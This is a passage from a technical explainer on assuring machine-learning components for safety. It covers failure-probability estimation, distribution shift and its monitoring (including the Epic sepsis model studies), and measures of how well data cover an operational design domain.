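Photographs have too many pixels to divide into cells this way, so Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each image to a few numbers. They then estimate the operational profile in that smaller space and examine only a sample of cells around known images.

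On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the cell model reverses the ranking of two classifiers. A normally trained classifier has a test error of 8.5% but an estimated failure probability of 31.5%. A classifier trained on images altered to fool it has a test error of 16.3% and an estimated failure probability of 9.7%. The normally trained classifier often fails on slightly altered versions of images, and the cell model's estimate includes these failures while the ordinary test error doesn't. Which classifier is better in use depends on how often such alterations occur. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which is also a resemblance assumption, on a very small scale.

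They also tried the method on three applications:

- A simulated underwater robot has to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, in a virtual tank. Training on altered images lowered its estimated failure probability.
- A real wheeled robot recognises five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. The same kind of training cut its average precision on test images, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that so large a loss can make the robot less reliable.
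- CORONET is a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate for its decision model agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

None of these trials compares the estimate with failures recorded over a long period of real use, so they show that the calculation can be done but not that its predictions are accurate in the field.

The model rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the data set represents the operational profile. Dong and colleagues admit that this may not hold, since developers often balance their training data. They propose building a separate operational data set from records of similar products, expert judgement and simulated data. This is easier than collecting another test set because the profile concerns only which inputs occur, so the images need no labels.

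### What unlabelled field data can and cannot show

A trial fleet can collect unlabelled images cheaply, but labelling them takes time and money. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows what can be inferred from unlabelled data about the error rate of a classifier trained on one distribution and used on another. Its bounds on that error rate hold for any classifier, so they also apply when moving from a test set to the field.

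Their simplest bound adds three quantities: the error on the test distribution, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. In the example where night images make up half of the test and 5% of the field, the probability of night differs by 45 percentage points, so the distance is 90 points. The bound on the field error is 0.55% + 90%, or 90.55%, although the true rate is 0.145%. The bound is this loose because it allows for a classifier that gets every night image wrong, which the component does not do. Also, nobody can accurately estimate this distance from a finite sample for distributions in general.

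Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only the differences that matter to the classifiers that a training algorithm could produce. For any two such classifiers, one can count how often they disagree on test inputs and how often they disagree on field inputs. Let D be twice the largest gap between these two rates that any pair produces. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

field error ≤ test error + ½ D + λ

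The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any one classifier can achieve when its errors on the test distribution and in the field are added together. Call the classifier that achieves it the joint best. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the field, the component's error is at most the joint best's error plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree in the field at most ½ D more often than on test inputs.
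3. On test inputs, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives the component's test error, ½ D, and the joint best's errors in both settings, which together make λ.

Developers can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell test images from field images. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the estimate of D is low. In practice this method underestimates D, because finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable. A guarantee needs an estimate at least as high as the true D.

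Unlabelled data is not enough to calculate λ, however much there is. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that moves from one user to another. Suppose that two users receive exactly the same mix of mail, 30% of it newsletters, which the first user wants and the second regards as spam. The inputs do not differ, so D is zero. But any filter must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two users, so λ is 30%. A filter that is perfect for the first user is wrong about 30% of the second user's mail, and this error cannot be detected from the unlabelled messages.

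To estimate λ, developers need field data labelled with the correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of this data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. Their experiments classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and they treat λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for clothes. Classifiers did worse on clothing reviews when trained on reviews of products with a larger estimated distance from clothing. But for books and DVDs, that distance was well above one half, too large for the bound to give a useful error rate.

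Later theory has not removed the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that later bounds still combine the error in the original setting with a distance between the input distributions, and that a classifier may not carry over even when this distance is zero. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound for a reweighted classifier that avoids λ by assuming, without measurement, that the correct answer for each input is the same in both settings. The bound limits how far the classifier's error in the new setting can exceed the best achievable, using the distance between the input distributions, the sample size and the complexity of the classifier.

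For stop signs this assumption is fairly safe, because traffic law fixes what counts as a stop sign, in Munich as in Hamburg. The assumption is weaker for a component that judges whether a pedestrian is about to cross, since the same posture at the kerb may mean different things in different cities. In either case, the developers can argue for the assumption from what they know about signs or pedestrians, but they can test it only on labelled data from the field. If they drew 4,601 labelled signs at random from all those the cars meet, and the stop-sign component missed none, that would establish the target without any bound relating the test set to field data.

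## How operational data changes and how the change is measured

A test on newly labelled field images gives the failure rate for the roads and months in which the cars took those images. By the next winter, the same cars may drive more at night, or the road authority may have introduced a sign that no data set contains. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) in operation differs from the one behind the training or test data. Engineers classify shifts by which part of P(x, y) has changed, because this determines whether the old test result still holds and whether anyone can detect the change without new labels.

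### Kinds of shift

- Covariate shift: P_test(x) ≠ P_op(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. A fleet meets more stop signs at night, but each image keeps its correct answer.
- Label shift: P_test(y) ≠ P_op(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. Stop signs become more common among the signs on the road, but they look as they did before.
- Concept shift: P_test(y | x) ≠ P_op(y | x), while P(x) stays the same. A hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, so the same patient record now has a different correct answer.
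- New class: P_test(y = c) = 0 but P_op(y = c) > 0 for some class c. The road authority introduces a new sign.

Covariate shift can come from the vehicle as well as its environment. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that vibrate more as they age, and a module that measures temperature in Celsius when the system expects Fahrenheit. They also mention heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and owners taking their cars to another country.

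Label shift changes some performance measures but not others. The miss rate for stop signs is the share of encountered stop signs that the system misses, so it stays the same when stop signs become more common, although the number of misses per year rises. The share of alerts that are correct does change. Suppose a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises an alert for 60% of the patients who develop sepsis and 12% of those who don't. In a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, 24% of the alerts are correct. In one where only 2% do, 9% are correct.

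Authors disagree about how to categorize new classes. Hodge and colleagues count them as label shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count them as semantic shift, which they define as any change in P(y | x). Their example is a classifier trained on dogs and cats that encounters a fox. If its only outputs are "dog" and "cat", it misclassifies every fox. Under either definition, reweighting can correct a test result for an ordinary label shift but not for a class that the test set lacks.

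The system can also change its own operational data. Ashmore and colleagues point out that it alters its environment when it acts on its component's answers. For example, a car that avoids junctions where the component has raised warnings will encounter a smaller proportion of difficult signs than the test set contains.

In hospitals, a model's alerts can change the recorded outcomes later used to evaluate it. If doctors treat a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions". *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a lower score after deployment may mean the model is helping patients, and that a model that harms patients can keep a good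 score.

### Failures that researchers have measured

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how existing image classifiers performed on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare such classifiers. To try to avoid any shift, the researchers closely followed the original procedures when building the new sets. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

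Later classifiers lost less accuracy on the new test images than earlier ones did, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had adapted their classifiers to the old images over the years. The paper's explanation is that the new images are slightly harder, and that accuracy is very sensitive to small details of how people clean the data. Two teams that follow the same written procedure can therefore produce test sets on which the same component's error rate differs by more than ten percentage points. That difference is far larger than a safety target of 2 misses in 1,000 allows.

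Larger differences arise when the data come from another place. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur "in the wild". *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports one such shift in skin-cancer classification. In a 2019 challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images meant to better reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

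The best-documented case from actual use is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released in 2018 and that hundreds of hospitals installed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means the model had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's own documentation had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

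According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert therefore involved sepsis.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes partly from how sepsis was defined, not only from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The study therefore changed both the patients and the criteria for counting them as having sepsis, and a single score can't separate the two effects. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later checks of the same version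 at other sites produced scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

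The four systems still differed after the improvement. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would catch fewer than 60%. The model also did worse at the two systems that each consisted of a single specialist centre. Sepsis more often begins during the hospital stay at these centres, and Wong and colleagues suggest that such cases are harder to predict.

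The study's figures also leave out part of the operational data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases, and the 0.82 there does not apply to them.

The hospitals were acting on the alerts during the study, which could have raised the scores. A patient counts as a sepsis case only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

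### Comparing batches of inputs

A monitor for distribution shift works on batches of images, because a single image can't show that the proportions have changed. Suppose that 5% of the images used in the safety case are night images. The monitor counts the night images in each batch from the fleet and raises an alarm when there are too many to be explained by chance. A later section covers alarms on single unfamiliar inputs.

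In a batch of 3,100 independent images, 5% is 155. Chance alone produces 175 or more in about 5% of batches, so an alarm set at 175 has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the true share has risen to 6%, a batch contains 186 night images on average, and the count reaches 175 about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test. The required batch size n follows from

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

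where p₀ is the old share and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. The table applies the formula to the component from the previous section that misses 0.1% of stop signs by day and 1% at night, against a target of 0.2%:

| True share of night images | Independent images needed to detect the change from 5% | Miss rate in the field |
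|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | about 12,100 | 0.150% |
| 6% | about 3,100 | 0.154% |
| 10% | about 150 | 0.190% |
| 12% | about 80 | 0.208% |

The shift that violates the target is easy to detect. Detecting the other shift takes 12,100 images, but that shift hardly matters. With very large batches, a shift can be statistically significant without being dangerous. For example, with a million independent images, a rise from 5% to 5.1% would almost always trigger the alarm, although it adds less than 0.001 percentage points to the miss rate.

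These numbers again assume that the images are independent, but successive video frames are not. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3,100 in under two minutes, nearly all of them by day or nearly all at night. It would be better to count trips. A fleet of 100 cars that each make two trips a day needs about 16 days to record 3,100 trips. Trips are not independent with respect to fog either, because all the cars in a city drive through the same weather.

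False alarms also add up. A monitor that tests one batch a week at a 5% false-alarm rate raises two or three false alarms a year. If it tests 20 unrelated features of the images, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 64%. Developers can cut the rate for each feature to 0.25%, but detecting the rise from 5% to 6% then takes about 6,600 images instead of 3,100.

The calculation also treats the original 5% as known exactly. If the 5% is estimated from a sample, engineers need a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Each sample then needs about 6,400 images for the same false-alarm rate and power.

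Two-sample tests also work for quantities that vary continuously, such as brightness. The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of a set of images is a rising curve that shows, for each brightness level, the share of images that are no brighter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two such curves. Suppose five reference images have brightness 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five images from the road have 10, 15, 30, 75 and 85. The largest gap is 0.4, which occurs at level 30, for example, where the reference curve is at 0.2 and the road curve is at 0.6. But if one shuffles the ten values at random into two groups of five, the gap is at least 0.4 in 87% of the shuffles, so these samples provide almost no evidence of a shift.

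SafeML is a collection of distance measures of this kind with a procedure for using them at run time. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the steps:

1. Developers train the component on data they trust and keep these data as the reference.
2. In operation, the monitor collects incoming inputs in a buffer.
3. It calculates the statistical distance between the buffer and the reference.
4. It estimates by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, how often chance alone would produce so large a distance.
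5. It compares the distance with a threshold that the user has set. Below the threshold, the system trusts the component's decisions.

When the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor calls in a person. *Q-SafeML* (2025) adds that the distance helps estimate how far accuracy may have dropped, and that setting the threshold remains difficult. The method works with any kind of model. According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), researchers have tried it on network intrusion, automated driving and wind-turbine blade inspection, and DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites it.

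SafeML uses the training data as its reference. A monitor meant to check whether the calculated failure rate still holds should use the test data instead, because the developers measured the rate on those data.

Shifts in images are also hard to detect because images have so many dimensions. Tamang and colleagues write that nobody has settled on a best way to detect shifts in such data. A monitor that checks each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. For example, if 10% of the test images show rain, 10% show night, and the two are unrelated, then 1% show both. If rain in operation falls only at night, 10% of images show both, but the share of each feature is unchanged and the monitor detects nothing. One extension of SafeML calculates its distances on the values inside the neural network instead of on the raw input, which may capture some combinations.

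Engineers can also monitor the component's answers, which are simpler than its inputs. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who generated an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the third week before a health system's first case to 21% in the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained.

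The counts show that the patients changed, but they don't show that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short.

### What needs new labels

Input monitors cannot detect concept shift, just as the filter's errors in the spam example could not be found from unlabelled mail. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give a nearly pure example of concept shift in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, used for research, hospital quality reports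 and public health monitoring.

| Definition | Encounters that count as sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Public health (Adult Sepsis Event) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients, the model and its scores are the same in all three rows, so a hospital that switched definitions would change the model's measured performance without setting off an alarm. SafeML's rule of trusting decisions when the distance is small therefore holds only if P(y | x) has not changed.

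The labelled field data that would reveal such a change arrive late. Doctors may know only after days of treatment whether a patient had sepsis. Developers need many labelled stop signs because misses are rare. If a component's miss rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, detecting the change with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes roughly 9,000 newly labelled stop signs.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) suggests partial substitutes for labels. If a car's satellite position shows that it is on a British motorway, where a 30 mph sign is unlikely, a detected 30 mph sign is probably a false alarm. A pedestrian in a video can't vanish between two frames, so a disappearance suggests a detector error. If a drone's camera channels usually give matching results but start to agree less often, the data may have changed. Developers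 can also count events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops or drivers taking back control.

These checks catch errors that conflict with other information in the system. If the component misses a stop sign in every frame, there is no conflict to detect unless the car has a map of the signs. If fog degrades all the camera channels in the same way, their outputs may agree and still be wrong.

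### What a shift does to the safety case

When a detected shift undermines an assumption in the safety case, someone has to work out which claims still hold. Picardi and colleagues propose a procedure that extends AMLAS and starts before deployment. Developers go through the evidence, assumptions, contexts and justifications in the safety case, identify the conditions whose change would invalidate the argument, and set up a monitor for each one. For example, if a context box records that a speech recogniser was trained on adult voices, the developers need a monitor that detects speakers who are not adults.

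Another of the paper's examples is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87, in a car that meets the object once every ten hours. The classifier then makes an error on this object about once every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every five hours, errors become twice as frequent, although the accuracy is the same. A monitor can count how often the classifier reports the object and raise an alarm when the count rises. The count includes the classifier's mistakes, so it is only an estimate of how often the object appears.

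An alarm starts an impact assessment, which Picardi and colleagues leave to people because it requires understanding the safety case and why the monitor exists. For example, if an alarm shows that 6% of stop signs now appear at night, the developers can reweight the test result, find a miss rate of 0.154%, and correct the figures in the safety case. If the share is 12%, the miss rate no longer meets the target. The developers can then either keep the cars off the road at night, which narrows the claim without changing the component, or retrain the component.

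Retraining produces a new component, so the old test results do not apply to it. Even a small change in the training data can affect a network's behaviour unpredictably, so under current practice developers have to repeat the whole AMLAS process. Picardi and colleagues want to make the effort proportionate to the change. Their proposal draws on transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a network fixed and retrain only some layers. The developers would then justify the new images and their labels, and keep the existing argument for the old data and the fixed layers.

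It is unclear how much of the old argument the developers can safely keep. A network's answer depends on all its layers, so the retrained component can change the answers on old daytime images even if most of the network is the same. The developers therefore have to run the whole test again. This takes little work when the images already have labels, but after several rounds of retraining the test images are no longer unseen, because the developers have used earlier results on them to decide what to change. The ImageNet replication suggests that such reuse may do less damage than expected, though it tested classifiers that miss far more than 2 images in 1,000.

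Picardi and colleagues describe partial assurance as an open problem. They have no method yet for arguing the safety of a component that developers retrain step by step, and no guidance on when to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the scope.

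## Arguing that the data cover the intended operating conditions

To choose between gathering new data and restricting the scope, developers need to know which operating conditions their data lack. They can find out by listing the conditions in the operational design domain and checking whether the data include each one. A data set's coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or of their combinations, that it contains. This check requires no operational data, so developers can do it before deploying the first car.

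### The four properties of data in AMLAS

AMLAS requires developers to specify four properties of their data and to check that the development, test and verification sets all have them.

| Property | What the developers specify | Example | How they check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended setting | X-ray images must be representative of those from the machine types in use in UK hospitals | Compare the conditions of collection with those of use, and justify any gap |
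| Completeness | Which measurable variations the data must span | Road images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting | Search systematically for variations and combinations without samples |
| Accuracy | How correct the labels and measurements must be | Labels must mark the part of each pedestrian closest to the roadway | Review the labelling process, have experts check samples, and use diverse sources |
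| Balance | How the samples must be distributed over classes and features | A model for detecting kidney failure learned from data that were 93.6% male, so a requirement on gender was missing | Count the samples in each class and for each feature |

The X-ray requirement excludes images with artefacts from processing that UK machines don't use. Checking relevance is mostly a matter of judgement. Under AMLAS, a team that reuses data from US hospitals for a British system is expected to state how patients, policies and equipment differ and what effect this has, but there is no metric for whether the explanation is good enough. Ashmore and colleagues write that a data set with only German road signs would not be relevant for a system in the UK. The same objection applies to the British stop-sign detector with its German images.

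Label accuracy can have a large effect on the measured error rate. AMLAS cites a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels than when the labels came from the same specialists' majority vote. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a semi-automatic check for the labels of traffic-sign images. The check uses confident learning, which picks out labels that are probably wrong based on a classifier's predictions, and people then check and correct those labels. It is likely to miss labels that are wrong in the same way as the classifier.

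Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which concerns the data set alone, from completeness, which compares the data set with the operational domain. Suppose half the pictures in a data set show cows on grass and the other half show camels on sand. The classes are balanced, but the set has no cows on sand, so a classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

### Counting combinations

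Developers can measure completeness in four steps:

1. Describe the operational design domain by attributes, such as weather and time of day.
2. List the values each attribute can take. A continuous attribute, such as brightness, has to be divided into ranges, and the developers should justify the boundaries.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur.
4. Assign each image to its combination and count which combinations have images.

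AMLAS gives the example of a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Checking the data set against these combinations might show that it has no 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, in the early morning.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so engineers often count combinations of only two or three attributes at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the fraction of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in the data. The ten attributes form 45 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values each, or 720 two-way combinations, and 120 triples with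 64 each, or 7,680 three-way combinations.

As few as 28 well-chosen scenes can contain all 720 two-way combinations. Each scene contains 120 three-way combinations, so 28 scenes contain at most 3,360 of them:

| Combinations counted | Number | Share contained in the 28 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Two-way | 720 | 100% |
| Three-way | 7,680 | at most 44% |
| All ten attributes | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

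Complete two-way coverage can leave more than half of the three-way combinations untested. The data may include rain at night, half-hidden signs at night and half-hidden signs in rain, but no half-hidden sign on a rainy night. A component could handle every test scene and still miss every such sign.

Counting small combinations of parameter values comes from ordinary software testing, where interactions between only a few parameters cause most failures, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). It's less clear that this holds for neural networks, because a line of conventional code usually tests one or two variables, while a network's answer can depend on all the pixels in an image at once.

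One image per combination is also very little. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) let experts assign a weight to each value, and multiply the weights in a combination to get the number of images required. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, the data must include nine images of rain at night. In their example, 20 attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 two-way ones. There are 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 three-way combinations, although the paper prints 10,260. Their prototype, built for a detector of cars ahead, works out which scenes would add the most coverage and synthesises images of them. They show that finding the smallest set of scenes for full weighted three-way coverage is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always finds it.

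Developers can also compare two data sets using set difference coverage, the share of the combinations in one set that are missing from the other. If the test images contain 600 two-way combinations and 60 of these do not occur in the training images, the set difference is 10%. Comparing field images with test images in the same way would show untested combinations that cars encounter. The field images would need to be labeled with their conditions, but not with the correct answers.

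### How much of the domain real data cover

Measured coverage drops quickly as operating conditions are described in more detail. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) analysed 1,533 short recordings from two people who wore motion sensors during everyday activities. All 14 activities occur in the data, but only 44 of the 84 combinations of activity and sensor tilt (divided into six ranges) do, or 52%. With three levels of movement intensity added, 78 of 252 combinations occur, or 31%. Some of the missing combinations may be physically impossible, such as vigorous movement while lying still, so coverage of the possible ones is probably higher.

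Collecting more data adds little coverage if the new data are like the old. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.97 million rows of simulation data from VerticalCAS, a system that uses neural networks to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It describes each situation by the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed and the time until the two aircraft are closest. Dividing these into small ranges gives 192,000 combinations, of which the data contain 6,455, or 3.4%.

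Many of these combinations can't lead to a collision. For example, if one aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute and the other flies level, an altitude difference of more than about 630 feet can't shrink to a dangerous 100 feet within ten seconds. Stefani and colleagues removed such combinations and those in which the aircraft are moving apart. Of the remaining 76,416, the data contain 2,001, or 2.6%. The simulations were not designed to achieve coverage, so the low figures are not surprising.

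Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful for two of their choices. They left out aircraft that are moving apart, which can approach each other again if one levels off and reverses. They also left out the system's previous advice, which is one of its state variables and can take nine values, so a combination counts as covered even if the data contain only one of the nine.

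There is less evidence that higher coverage leads to better components. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites a failure analysis in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. This supports using coverage to choose training data, but it doesn't show that a test with higher coverage predicts the failure rate on the road more accurately.

### Estimating what the data have not shown

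Coverage depends on a list of the possible combinations. The Good–Turing estimate only needs a rule for deciding when two scenes are of the same type. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The estimate is

probability that the next scene is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

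where n is the number of recorded scenes and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them. If 30 of 10,000 recorded scenes belong to types seen once, about 0.3% of future scenes will be of a type that the recordings do not contain.

To see why, suppose one of the 10,000 scenes is removed. The other 9,999 still include its type unless it was the only example, which is true of 30 scenes. So 30 of the 10,000 scenes are of a type not found among the others, and the next scene should have about the same chance of being a new type. The number 30 is partly due to chance, and another 10,000 scenes might have given 20 or 40.

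In the stop-sign example, if every scene contains a stop sign and the component misses every sign in scenes of unseen types, these scenes alone cause a miss rate of 0.3%, above the target of 0.2%. In practice, the component will probably detect the signs in many of these scenes, because a new type of scene can look much like a familiar one.

The reasoning works only if the next scene comes from the same source as the recorded ones, so *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) assumes that the data are a random sample. If a fleet records its 10,000 scenes in summer and 15% of its scenes the following winter have snow, the estimate is still 0.3%, although at least 15% of the winter scenes are of unseen types.

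The way developers collect data can reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero. If the recordings contain ten consecutive frames of each scene, every type occurs at least ten times, so f₁, the number of types seen exactly once, is 0. The same happens if a team works through a list of combinations and photographs each one at least twice. The estimate requires a random sample of operation, so data gathered to achieve high coverage are unsuitable for it, and it can't serve as evidence that the test data resemble operation.

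Moderate departures from the assumption may do less harm. *Forking* (2026), a study of how language models overfit when they see the same text repeatedly, used Good–Turing to predict how often new text would continue a short word sequence in a way not seen in the training text. The predictions were 6% to 14% below the measured rates. They were also too low when the two texts compared were halves from the same part of the training text, so differences between the texts were not the only cause. Natural text also violates the method's independence assumption.

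Pal and colleagues extend the idea to types that appear only rarely in the data. Their "blind-spot mass" is the share of operation that belongs to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a threshold of five, they report about 95% both for the motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. But they calculated these figures from the observed frequencies, not with Good–Turing. Observed frequencies give a type without examples a probability of zero, so the figures leave out unseen types and measure only the share of the collected data that belongs to types with fewer than five examples. Dividing the data into finer types raises this share, and Pal and colleagues used an especially fine division for the motion data, so the agreement between the two fields isn't strong evidence of a general pattern.

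### What a covered combination leaves open

A data set can contain nearly all the intended operating conditions and still have them in the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found this in their simulation data for *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They divided the differences in altitude into intervals, and the data filled about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended over the whole range of ±2,800 feet.

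They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the target share of range x and Q(x) is its share in the data. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical, and it is large when the data are scarce where the target expects many. Stefani and colleagues propose to treat values of 0.5 or more as a failure, because EASA sets no threshold, and the altitude data scored 1.04. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". But by the formula in the paper, data that are this concentrated should fail on that measure too.

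The target distribution in this study came from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, so the bad score shows that the data differ from what experts expect. Nobody has compared the data or the experts' expectations with recorded flights. Stefani and colleagues recommend using real-world data for the target where they exist, but developers often don't have such data before deployment.

Coverage also depends on someone having named the relevant attributes, so it has the same weakness as the stop-sign list without snow. Ashmore and colleagues identify measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open problem. One partial remedy is to compare the list with recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures for automated driving, one for how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover and one for how much of the recorded driving fits the list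 of scenarios. Recordings that don't fit any scenario show that the list is incomplete. But if the list doesn't mention mud on the lens, a picture taken through a muddy lens may still fit it as "half hidden, cloudy", and the missing attribute goes unnoticed.

Finally, the component may treat two images with the same combination of values differently. A branch that hides the left half of a stop sign and a sticker that hides the right half both count as 50% occlusion, but the component may recognise only one of the signs. In the VerticalCAS study, Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if the data contain one example of it, and acknowledge that this shows that the system was tried there but not that it behaved correctly.

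Showing that a component behaves correctly under each combination of operating conditions takes far more data than showing that the data include every combination. To establish with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one combination is below 1%, developers need 299 independent images without a miss. Testing all 16,856 combinations in the AMLAS example this way would take about five million images, and a 1% miss rate is still five times the target for the stop-sign component. In practice, developers have to assume that results from one combination carry over to similar ones.

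### Coverage inside the network

Images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network, so some researchers measure coverage in the network itself. A neural network consists of units called neurons, each of which calculates a number from the outputs of earlier ones. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from conventional software, where testers check that their tests have run every part of the code, because a part that no test has run could contain an undiscovered error. The same might be true of a neuron that no test image has activated.

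The reason to look inside the network is that the developers' attributes may not match the features it uses. Stefani and colleagues point out that a network can represent very different inputs in nearly the same way, or similar inputs in very different ways. They regard coverage of the inputs and coverage of the internal representation as complementary. Testing guided by the network's internal structure can also find adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool the network, which Cheng and colleagues describe as one of the major benefits that its proponents claim.

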